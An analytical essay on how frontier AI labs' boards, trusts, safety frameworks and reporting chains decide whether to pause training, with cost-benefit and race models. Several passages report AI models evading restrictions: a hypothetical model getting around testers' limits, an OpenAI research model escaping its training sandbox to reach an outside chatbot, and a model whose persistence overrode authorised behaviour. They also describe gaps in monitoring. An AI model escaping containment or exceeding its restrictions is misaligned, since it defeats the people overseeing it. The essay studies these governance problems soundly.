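The directors of Ben & Jerry's defied the owner at great cost and did not get what they wanted. That fits Fried and Reiter's account better than it fits amoral drift. Still, Ben & Jerry's itself no longer licenses its name in the occupied territories, and a director who mainly wanted the company to have no part in those sales might call that a partial success. The directors had also served for two decades without a public fight and had apparently saved a factory. Fried and Reiter acknowledge the quiet decades, but they base their verdict on the last five years.

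OpenAI's crisis gives some support to each theory. The directors acted drastically, as Fried and Reiter fear, and then gave in to Microsoft and to employees with valuable shares, which is how amoral drift is supposed to work. But if Helen Toner is right that the dismissal was not about AI safety, the episode is only weak evidence that a safety mission makes directors reckless, because boards with no public mission also dismiss chief executives they no longer trust.

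Anthropic has had no public clash, and both theories can explain that. Its trustees may be sensible, afraid of the kill switch, or too close to the company to object, or they may have had no reason to intervene yet. Fried and Reiter list several explanations of their own and say they don't know which is right.

Three companies are too few to settle the matter, and some failures are harder to see than others. Guardians who go too far draw lawsuits and headlines, but when they do too little, a risky model goes on sale on schedule and nobody outside the company hears that a trustee had doubts. Counting known failures will therefore make guardians look more reckless than they are.

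A larger body of evidence comes from Denmark, where charitable foundations control many big companies and choose their own board members. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) describes the research as mixed but fairly positive. These companies usually perform about as well financially as others, often with somewhat less risk. There is less evidence on social benefits, but it suggests that they do at least as well there too. These findings count against the idea that boards become destructive whenever nobody can remove them.

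Fried and Reiter reply that the comparison is misleading because the foundation behind Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, pays for medical research out of the company's profits, so it wants roughly what other investors want. A guardian that may have to stop its company's best-selling product is in a different position. They are right about that difference, so the Danish record provides little evidence of how guardians behave when safety and profit conflict sharply.

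### Whether investors should hold the switch

Fried and Reiter do not think a kill switch would defeat a justified pause. They expect that if humanity were really in danger, most investors would not want to remove the trustees, and the rest might hesitate for fear of public anger or government intervention. They think investors would use the switch mainly against trustees who were behaving unreasonably.

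This works best when everyone can see the danger. A board is more likely to face a disputed test result and a small chance of disaster. An investor could sincerely think that a six-month pause was an overreaction. The investor would also bear part of the pause's cost, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people who own no shares. Trustees who foresee that reaction may ask for a shorter pause or none. Fried and Reiter accept that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do much for the public, since rivals without guardians would take up whatever work those companies abandoned.

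McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest letting AI safety organisations, employees or the government choose a few directors. Trustees would then have to answer to people who, unlike investors, don't lose money from every delay. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also warn that unusual company structures could give regulators a false sense of security and lead to less oversight than AI needs.

At Anthropic, the founders now matter more than the investors. If at least four founders and the trust's directors agreed on a pause, outside shareholders could complain or sell their shares but not vote them out. If the trustees wanted a pause and the founders did not, the trustees would have to replace directors, probably including Daniela Amodei, and hope that the founders and employees did not respond by ending the trust. One of the "murkier aspects" of the arrangement, according to the Los Angeles Times, is what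 would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety.

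## How a warning reaches the people who can stop the work

Anthropic's trustees can replace most of the company's directors, and Elon Musk can choose all of SpaceX's, but they can act on a danger only if they know about it. The people with the power to stop a training run seldom test models themselves. They rely on employees to decide what to measure, what a result means, and whether it is important enough to report to senior staff.

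Suppose a lab is halfway through training a model. In 3 of 200 trials, the model gets around a restriction the testers told it to respect. This result has to pass through a safety team, an internal committee and an executive before it reaches the board.

### From a test result to the boardroom

The testers might have missed the behaviour. Companies mostly find the dangers they test for, and almost none has promised to look for unfamiliar ones, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the frameworks of twelve companies. Monitoring has gaps too. Before the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. In August Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice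 a gap in an automated filter against chemical and biological misuse, according to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company then revised an earlier risk rating for the worse, and executives who had relied on the old rating had no way of knowing it was wrong.

The safety team must interpret the testers' results. Three failures in 200 trials could mean that the model is starting to resist control, or that the test was badly designed. Repeating the test with more trials might take a week, while training continues. Results also lose detail as people pass them up to executives. For example, the testers might record 3 failures in 200 trials, their manager might describe the behaviour as rare, and a slide for executives might list no major concerns. Each description could be defended, but the executives would not learn about the failures.

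A committee makes a warning harder to suppress because several people hear it. At OpenAI, staff compile one report on a model's dangerous abilities and another on the planned safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group reviews both. Google's internal safety councils do similar work. But committee members can delay a warning by asking for more evidence, and executives may not have to wait for their advice. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets its leaders decide without the group's participation.

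The executive who signs off may also be the person who most wants the model finished. At Amazon, a report that a model has crossed a threshold goes to the senior vice president in charge of developing it, along with the chief security officer and a lawyer. That senior vice president might reasonably accept a small risk. The board would then hear about the problem after management had settled it, when directors tend to ask fewer questions.

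Timing also limits what directors can do. If they meet every two months, they might not hear a warning raised just after a meeting until the training run is almost over, unless someone calls an emergency session. They cannot realistically stop an incident that unfolds within hours, though they can set the rules for handling one and decide whether work restarts. Their oversight duty requires a system for reporting risks this serious to them, but sets no deadline for those reports.

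Employees can sometimes bypass the reporting chain. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, staff could anonymously report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic promised to create a way to take complaints about that officer to the directors. OpenAI's framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise to protect people who used it from retaliation. Such channels mostly exist for reporting broken rules, so a tester worried about 3 failures in 200 has no breach to report if the company's framework allows training to continue with that result.

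### What the companies have promised

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares companies' promises in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The elements it lists include conditions for halting development and arrangements for accountability. The table shows how much these vary. Companies revise their safety policies often, so each row gives the date of the version it describes.

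| Company | What triggers a stop | Who decides | Must the board hear of it? | Can a rival's progress loosen the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | A model reaches a critical capability level without an adequate safety case; release waits | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" | No stated duty | Possibly; Google says its measures protect society only if other developers match them |
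| Meta (February 2025) | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and safeguards fail; development stops | Senior leaders | No stated duty | Yes, in effect, because Meta compares its model with what already exists |
| xAI (August 2025) | Running a system would add a "material and unjustifiable" risk; xAI "may" shut it down | Not named | No stated duty | No explicit clause |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Microsoft cannot sufficiently reduce a serious risk; development and release pause | Designated senior executives | No stated duty | Partly; Microsoft considers what a model adds to available tools |
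| Amazon (February 2025) | A model crosses a critical threshold without adequate safeguards; release waits | Senior executives | No stated duty | No explicit clause |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High" capability blocks release until safeguards are adequate; "Critical" also requires safeguards during development | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board's safety committee oversees decisions and can demand reports | Yes, under stated conditions |
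| Anthropic (February 2026) | Serious catastrophic risk, if Anthropic also has a significant lead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes; the board must also approve some risk reports | Yes |

Several of these rules would delay a release but not training. A lab could comply with such a rule while training a more dangerous model and using it internally. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is stricter once a model reaches its "Critical" level. It then requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

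Small differences in wording can decide whether a rule ever applies. Meta's promise to stop development is firm, but it applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which it cannot do if another company's model already makes the attack possible. A careless release by a competitor could therefore free Meta to continue. xAI promises less and keeps the discretion not to do even that. Stelling and colleagues found that between February and August 2025 xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards.

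OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the danger had changed and that relaxing the requirements would not add meaningfully to it. It also says it would announce the decision and keep stronger protections than the other developer. These conditions make it harder to use competition as an excuse, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them.

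OpenAI staff also have to apply two frameworks. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* uses legal thresholds based on computing power, while the older Preparedness Framework does not and may define catastrophic risk differently. A warning could therefore count under only one of them. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

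### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. It loosened the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, version 3, it would delay dangerous work only if it had a significant lead over other developers, and only while that lead lasted.

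Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop alone. The company also said testing had been less conclusive than it had hoped. Its staff often could not show whether a model was dangerous or safe, so a rule that depended on crossing a clear line was hard to apply. It had also expected governments to turn policies like its own into law, but this had mostly not happened.

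In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a detailed risk report every few months and a plan for improving its safeguards. It also separated the steps it would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should take.

In a close race, no lab has a significant lead. Three labs with the same policy and equally good models could all believe that a pause was justified, yet the policy would not require any of them to stop. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry over time. Anthropic also judges its own lead, using information about its unreleased models that outsiders lack.

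Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern with TIME, that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Employees, journalists and directors can see when a company breaks a fixed promise. Under the new policy, they would have to dispute a long argument about overall risk, which is harder to do in a board meeting.

Anthropic at least explained its changes at length in public, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with changes that other companies made without explanation. The old policy relied mainly on a threshold, but under the new one the directors and the trust must approve a risk report that depends heavily on what competitors are doing. An executive who wants to use the competitive argument must therefore persuade people outside management, though those people may know little about competitors beyond what management tells them.

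When OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, Anthropic said its commitment to safe scaling had not changed and its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, Axios reported. OpenAI's decision weakens the claim that a company cannot stop alone. But OpenAI stopped only for weeks, and Anthropic's argument is much stronger when applied to a year-long pause.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

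Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company would reach this threshold when its models helped it make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all its internal AI development. If the company recorded the crossing late, it would have more time to prepare these measures, even if the danger had already arrived.

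In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

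METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

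The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR itself estimated that in October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Readers therefore needed to know that the company might already have crossed its threshold. The private report included this information, but the public one gave a firmer answer than the evidence supported. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which version its directors read more closely.

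METR had criticised the same part of Anthropic's previous report, from February. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. METR doubted the reliability of a staff survey and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. So Anthropic knew that its reasoning on this question needed outside scrutiny. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

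Anthropic said in a 10 November amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra had already said that the threshold looked crossed, in a comment thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Outsiders still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent about eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they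 made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

The second reason is serious, because publishing how to speed up AI research would add to the risk METR was measuring. But it does not apply to Anthropic's own directors and trustees, who could read the evidence in confidence. McCandlish, who defends the redactions, is also the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two executives who make the company's final judgement on risk.

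METR takes donations and refuses payment for its evaluations, but it depends on companies for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that companies' policies still determine how much evaluators can see. The terms vary even at one company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither. Since then, it has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's.

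### How the frameworks scored on oversight

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, published their study in December 2025. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the practice, and up to 100% if its commitment could hardly be better. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises. One researcher made the first assessment of governance, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

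The median company scored 20% on governance. A company that matched the best performer on each criterion would have scored 75%, so other companies were already doing most of what the median company lacked. The table gives the results for seven developers.

| Company | Governance overall | Board risk committee | Oversight body outside the board | Executive risk officer | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
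| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Amazon | 21% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% | 0% | 10% |

To score well on the board criterion, a company had to describe a committee of directors that oversees AI risk. OpenAI scored well because its Safety and Security Committee can demand information and its board can reverse management's decisions. Anthropic scored 25% because it had no designated risk committee at the time, although its directors approved its policy and received reports on its models. It has since created a committee, so that score is out of date. Anthropic scored 75% for oversight from outside the board because of its trust.

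The companies did much better at describing who approves a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for their procedures for deciding whether to go ahead, so many had written down who signs off without saying who checks that person's judgement. All twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish, the protection METR lacked at Anthropic.

The scores measure published promises, and a company's practices can be better or worse than its documents suggest. xAI, for example, promised to share test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. The researchers also scored whether a practice was present, not whether it worked. OpenAI's 90% doesn't reflect how many of its committee's members also sit on the company's board. SaferAI also had a possible conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company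 that came second on governance with 38%.

Even so, the ranking is informative about Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. These large listed companies have long experience of audit committees and financial controls, but they had written little of it into their rules for dangerous models.

### Risk committees and internal auditors

Banks and other regulated companies often divide responsibility for risk into three "lines". The people who run a business manage its risks day to day. A separate risk department advises and challenges them. Internal auditors check whether the first two groups are doing their jobs. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee, so that executives cannot filter the auditors' findings.

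AI companies mostly have the first line and parts of the second. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approved decisions and also oversaw compliance with the policy, which meant partly checking their own work. Because the officer had both roles, Stelling and colleagues could not tell which line the position belonged to.

Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, argued in a 2023 paper that frontier developers need an internal audit function. Its staff could look for weak risk management, give directors a more accurate picture of risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. In the case of the 3 failures in 200, an auditor could compare the testers' original record with the slide that executives saw, and tell the directors that someone had left the result out. The auditor would not need to decide whether the model was dangerous.

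Schuett also noted that auditors slow work down, can be captured by senior managers, and are useful only if they can recognise bad practice. The last problem is acute in AI because few people understand both auditing and model evaluations, and most of those who do could earn more at a lab.

An outside auditor may be more independent, but its assignment can be too narrow. Under the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." Such a reviewer could confirm that staff ran every required test without assessing whether the tests were any good.

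These reports can go to a board risk committee, whose members can meet more often than the full board, learn the subject, and question the head of safety without the chief executive in the room. Boeing's directors settled the lawsuit over the 737 MAX crashes. By the time of the door-plug accident in 2024, they had such a committee, and its frequent meetings helped them get the lawsuit over that accident dismissed. But if a committee got all its information from management, it would only hear the softened version of a warning more often. It would need its own budget for experts and a rule that certain results, such as any successful escape from a test environment, go to its chair within a day.

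Management committees for AI risk are rarer than board committees. G42 was the only company in the study with a formal one. The committee included G42's head of technology risk and its general counsel. Meta and Amazon received partial credit, and the other nine companies scored zero.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI began stopping work immediately after the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI says it first paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

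On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have "Critical" hacking skills, so this part of the response followed its written rule on safeguards during development. The breach itself had crossed no such threshold, and OpenAI reacted to it because something had gone wrong.

OpenAI announced the pause publicly on 18 August, saying it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run did not restart until 28 August. Other research involving Astra remained paused until staff could move it to more secure systems. OpenAI said all this had caused "great cost and delays", but its customers noticed little. By 11 September the company had launched GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so high that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being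 responsible*.

OpenAI has not named the person who ordered the pause. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the pause to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and Sam Altman discussed it in an interview. This suggests executives made the decision. OpenAI did not mention any role for directors in its announcement.

OpenAI's main change to the chain of warnings was a deadline. It now aimed to alert its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If those teams could not confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to pause the run or test, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains. This reversed the usual burden of proof, so a junior employee who was unsure no longer had to convince an executive that the danger was real.

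OpenAI estimated that better monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. The monitoring also relied partly on the models' written reasoning, which does not always reflect what they are doing.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

The new procedure failed about a month later. On 20 September, an internal research model got past the internet restrictions on its training environment and reached an outside chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring detected it, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and they were confused about whether it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

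In this case the warning arrived on time and a person read it, but it was unclear who had to act. Under the August rule, staff had 30 minutes to either rule out a false alarm or pause, and they took several times as long.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The pause therefore depended on a result instead of a date, but OpenAI did not say in advance what evidence would be enough or who would judge it.

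Business Standard reports that OpenAI used AI agents to search the services that still gave its training systems limited internet access, and found weaknesses in almost all of them. The company resumed frontier training with no live internet access. It also built a central system, called Control Room, that can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, even if the software running the job does not respond. That fixes the mechanical failure of 20 September, but someone still has to give the instruction. The confusion among staff could recur unless OpenAI has also made clear who is responsible for giving it.

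During the same pause, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", Beaumont reports. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was not satisfied with how the model balanced this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. This is one of the clearest public cases of a warning from researchers delaying a release. OpenAI announced the delay the day before its annual developer conference, when a launch would have attracted the most attention.

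OpenAI has not documented a decision by its directors in any of these cases. In November it described the Safety and Security Committee's general oversight of its safety decisions, but did not say whether the committee had ordered, approved or ended either pause. The committee's chair described two delays in court, but he testified before the trial ended in May, so those delays came earlier. Directors could not have intervened during the two and a half hours on 20 September, but they had eleven days to consider whether training should restart. OpenAI has not said whether anyone consulted them.

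## How to weigh catastrophe against profit and competition

When executives ask a board whether to restart a training run, the directors have to weigh lost sales, which the finance department can estimate, against a catastrophe that has never happened. Simple arithmetic helps, mainly by showing why shareholders and the public can want different decisions given the same evidence.

### The break-even point

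Let c be the cost of a pause to the company, V the value of the company, and H the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone. Let p be how much the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe if nobody else takes up the paused work. For example, if safety work during the pause lowers the probability from 3% to 1%, p is two percentage points.

If a pause costs c and lowers the probability of a catastrophe by p, whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the catastrophe would destroy. Shareholders would lose the value of the company, V, so they gain from the pause if p is greater than c/V. Society would lose H, so it gains if p is greater than c/H. Because H is far larger than V, a very small cut in risk can make a pause worthwhile for society while leaving shareholders worse off.

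Competitors may respond to the pause by training similar models. If they recreate a share r of the risk, the pause cuts the probability of catastrophe by p(1 − r) instead of p, and both break-even points rise. When r is 0.8, p has to be five times as large to justify the same cost.

Anthropic is a convenient example because it sells little except access to its models and its shares have a market price. It was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. The other figures are assumptions. The pause costs $50 billion, and rivals recreate either none of the risk or 80% of it. A catastrophe does $500 trillion of harm, roughly four years of world economic output. That is about $62,500 for each person alive, which is very low for human extinction.

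| Who bears the loss | Value at stake | Break-even p if r = 0 | Break-even p if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's shareholders | $1.75 trillion | 2.9% | 14.3% |
| Society | $500 trillion | 0.01% | 0.05% |

Suppose the safety team thinks a pause would cut the risk by one percentage point. With no rivals, shareholders would pay $50 billion for an expected benefit of $17.5 billion, while society's expected benefit would be $5 trillion. If rivals recreated 80% of the risk removed, society's expected benefit would still be $1 trillion. The pause would be worthwhile for society unless rivals recreated more than 99% of that risk. So "our competitors would do it anyway" is a much better argument against pausing for shareholders than for the public, unless competitors would replace nearly all the risk or add to it.

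The result also depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe would be. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of AI agents taking over much of the internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the harm were $300 billion, a pause costing $50 billion would have to cut its probability by about 17 percentage points to break even, even counting all of society's losses.

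### What a pause might cost Anthropic

Judging by Anthropic's accounts, a delay of about three months could plausibly cost $50 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, according to thezvi. If revenue kept growing at that rate, a pause that set growth back by one quarter would cost about $57 billion in sales over the following year. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since few companies grow so fast for long and sales are not profit, but it could be larger if customers who left for a better model never came back.

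The company could survive a loss of that size, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But stopping a training run would save it little on computing. thezvi reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, "regardless of actual usage." During a pause, it could use that computing power to serve customers or do safety research.

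Directors cannot assume that any announced delay will lower their company's share price. On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. That added more than $100 billion to the company's value. The delay may have had little to do with the rise, because Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month. Amodei also wrote that Claude had sped up Anthropic's efforts to replace software it bought from others, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

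### Why owners have different thresholds

Most large investors own shares in many companies, and a worldwide catastrophe would hit all of them. Suppose an investor has $1 million in shares, including $10,000 in Anthropic. A pause that cost Anthropic $50 billion would cost this investor about $286, while a catastrophe that wiped out the stock market would cost the whole $1 million. The investor breaks even if the pause cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 0.03 percentage points, a hundredth of the reduction needed for someone who owns only Anthropic shares. The threshold is lower if the investor also owns shares in the rivals that would gain Anthropic's customers. However, a Delaware court has held that directors have no duty to protect their shareholders' other investments.

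Limited liability raises the company's threshold for pausing. Shareholders can lose the value of their shares, but victims cannot make them pay the company's remaining debts once its money runs out. If Anthropic caused $5 trillion of damage, the victims could recover at most about $1.75 trillion, and other people would bear the remaining 65%. For shareholders to break even, a $50 billion pause would have to cut the risk of such a disaster by 2.9 percentage points, compared with one point if they had to cover the full damage. For a start-up worth $20 billion, a $5 billion pause would have to cut the risk by 25 points, because the pause would cost the owners a quarter of the most they could lose in a disaster.

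For this reason, lawsuits alone are unlikely to make labs careful enough. Amodei wants to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and to add regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calling liability a vital tool that is not enough by itself.

Share prices are also a poor guide to the risk of extinction. Anthropic's stock and bonds would "perform identically" if AI killed everyone, thezvi remarks. No investor could collect on a bet on extinction, so investors choose assets based on what those assets will be worth if people survive. A rising share price therefore gives the board no evidence that a model is safe.

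A pause can be easier to justify for a lab with a rich parent than for a lab that is the whole company. Suppose the parent is worth $4 trillion, mostly from other businesses, and a pause costs the same $50 billion. If a catastrophe would destroy all those businesses, the parent's shareholders break even if the pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 1.25 percentage points, less than half of the 2.9 points for Anthropic. The parent's other businesses can also support the lab during a long pause, as SpaceX's could.

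The parent's advantage shrinks in a smaller disaster that ruins only the lab. A parent that is not liable for the lab's debts might lose only the value of its stake. Pausing may also cost more for a parent such as Google, whose other products depend on the lab's models.

### Benefits, guesswork and a safety lead

The formula counts the company's losses from a pause but not the losses of people who would have benefited from better AI. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If faster AI progress were worth $10 trillion a year to the world, a six-month halt by every lab would cost $5 trillion. For society to break even, the halt would have to cut the risk by about one percentage point, a hundred times the figure in the table. This is a serious argument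 against long pauses, but it is weaker against a pause by one lab, because competitors would still supply many of the same benefits.

Nobody can measure p, the difference between the probability of catastrophe with the pause and without it, because such an event has no track record. A safety team might in good faith estimate p at anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. That whole range is above society's break-even point in the table, so the public would not need a more precise estimate. Shareholders would, because their break-even point of 2.9% falls within the range.

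A short pause can be worth its cost just for what the lab might learn. If two weeks of testing cost $2 billion, Anthropic's shareholders would break even if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.1 percentage points. The board could then extend the pause if the results were bad. Directors who consider only a six-month pause or no pause at all overestimate how much a pause has to cost.

The value of p also depends on how the lab uses the pause. If engineers only wait and then resume the same run with the same safeguards, they have postponed the danger without reducing it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) treats the risk from AI as something developers can change by their choices. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei wants them to use extra time to improve daily operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study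 of what happens inside a model).

Finally, a careful lab may reduce risk by staying ahead. If it stops and a reckless competitor takes the lead, r could be greater than 1, meaning the pause makes catastrophe more likely. Anthropic gave a version of this argument when it stopped promising to pause alone. Amodei also says a leader can move the rest of the industry towards safer practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become more interested in that practice.

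Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the field, which raises the risk he wants to reduce. Mowshowitz adds, and Amodei concedes, that a company can set a good example from second place. The argument for staying in the lead is strongest against a long pause. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks that only a few months usually separate the leading American labs, and that Chinese models rarely trail them by more than a year. A lab with a three-month lead could stop for six weeks and still be in front. A year's pause would almost certainly put another lab in front, and the board would need to consider which one.

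### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs, A and B, are each worth $1.75 trillion, and each is planning a training run with a 2% chance of a catastrophe that would destroy both companies. Every run that goes ahead then costs each company an expected $35 billion. If one lab pauses alone, it loses $50 billion of business, and the other gains $40 billion. If both pause, neither can take the other's customers, and each loses only $10 billion from the delay. The table adds up these gains and losses. All figures in this example are illustrative.

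| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | Each loses $10 billion | A loses $85 billion, B gains $5 billion |
| **A continues** | A gains $5 billion, B loses $85 billion | Each loses $70 billion |

Whatever B does, A is $15 billion better off continuing. If B pauses, A gains $5 billion instead of losing $10 billion. If B continues, A loses $70 billion instead of $85 billion. B faces the same choice, so both labs continue and lose $70 billion each, although they would have lost only $10 billion each if both had paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause would not be enough, since each lab would still be $15 billion better off breaking it. A penalty of more than $15 billion for breaking the promise would make pausing the better choice.

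Now suppose a lab that continues alone gains only $20 billion of business, perhaps because customers dislike what it is doing. After subtracting the $35 billion risk from its own run, it loses $15 billion, which is worse than the $10 billion it would lose by pausing too. Each lab now prefers to do whatever it expects the other to do, so good evidence that the other has paused is enough to make it pause, without a penalty.

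With the original numbers, each lab would pause whatever its rival did if it thought its own run carried more than a 2.9% chance of catastrophe. But Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that each lab might think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Felstead thinks the labs ignored the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause because none could be sure its rivals would stop too.

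The best-known formal model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins, and its AI is more likely to cause a disaster the more safety it gave up. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, and so does hostility between them, because each team then cares more about stopping the others from winning.

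In the model, knowing how capable their rivals are can also lead teams to take more risks. A leader that sees a competitor close behind takes only the precautions its lead allows. This is a reason for caution about publishing every advance. Inspections need not create the same problem, because an inspector can confirm that a rival has stopped without revealing how good its models are.

A more recent model, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, has two players who may differ in capability. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four outcomes: both players pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the one behind sprints to catch up. In the last case, the player behind stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not if it has fewer chips. This counts against American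 proposals that rely on denying chips to China, although fewer chips would at least slow the sprint.

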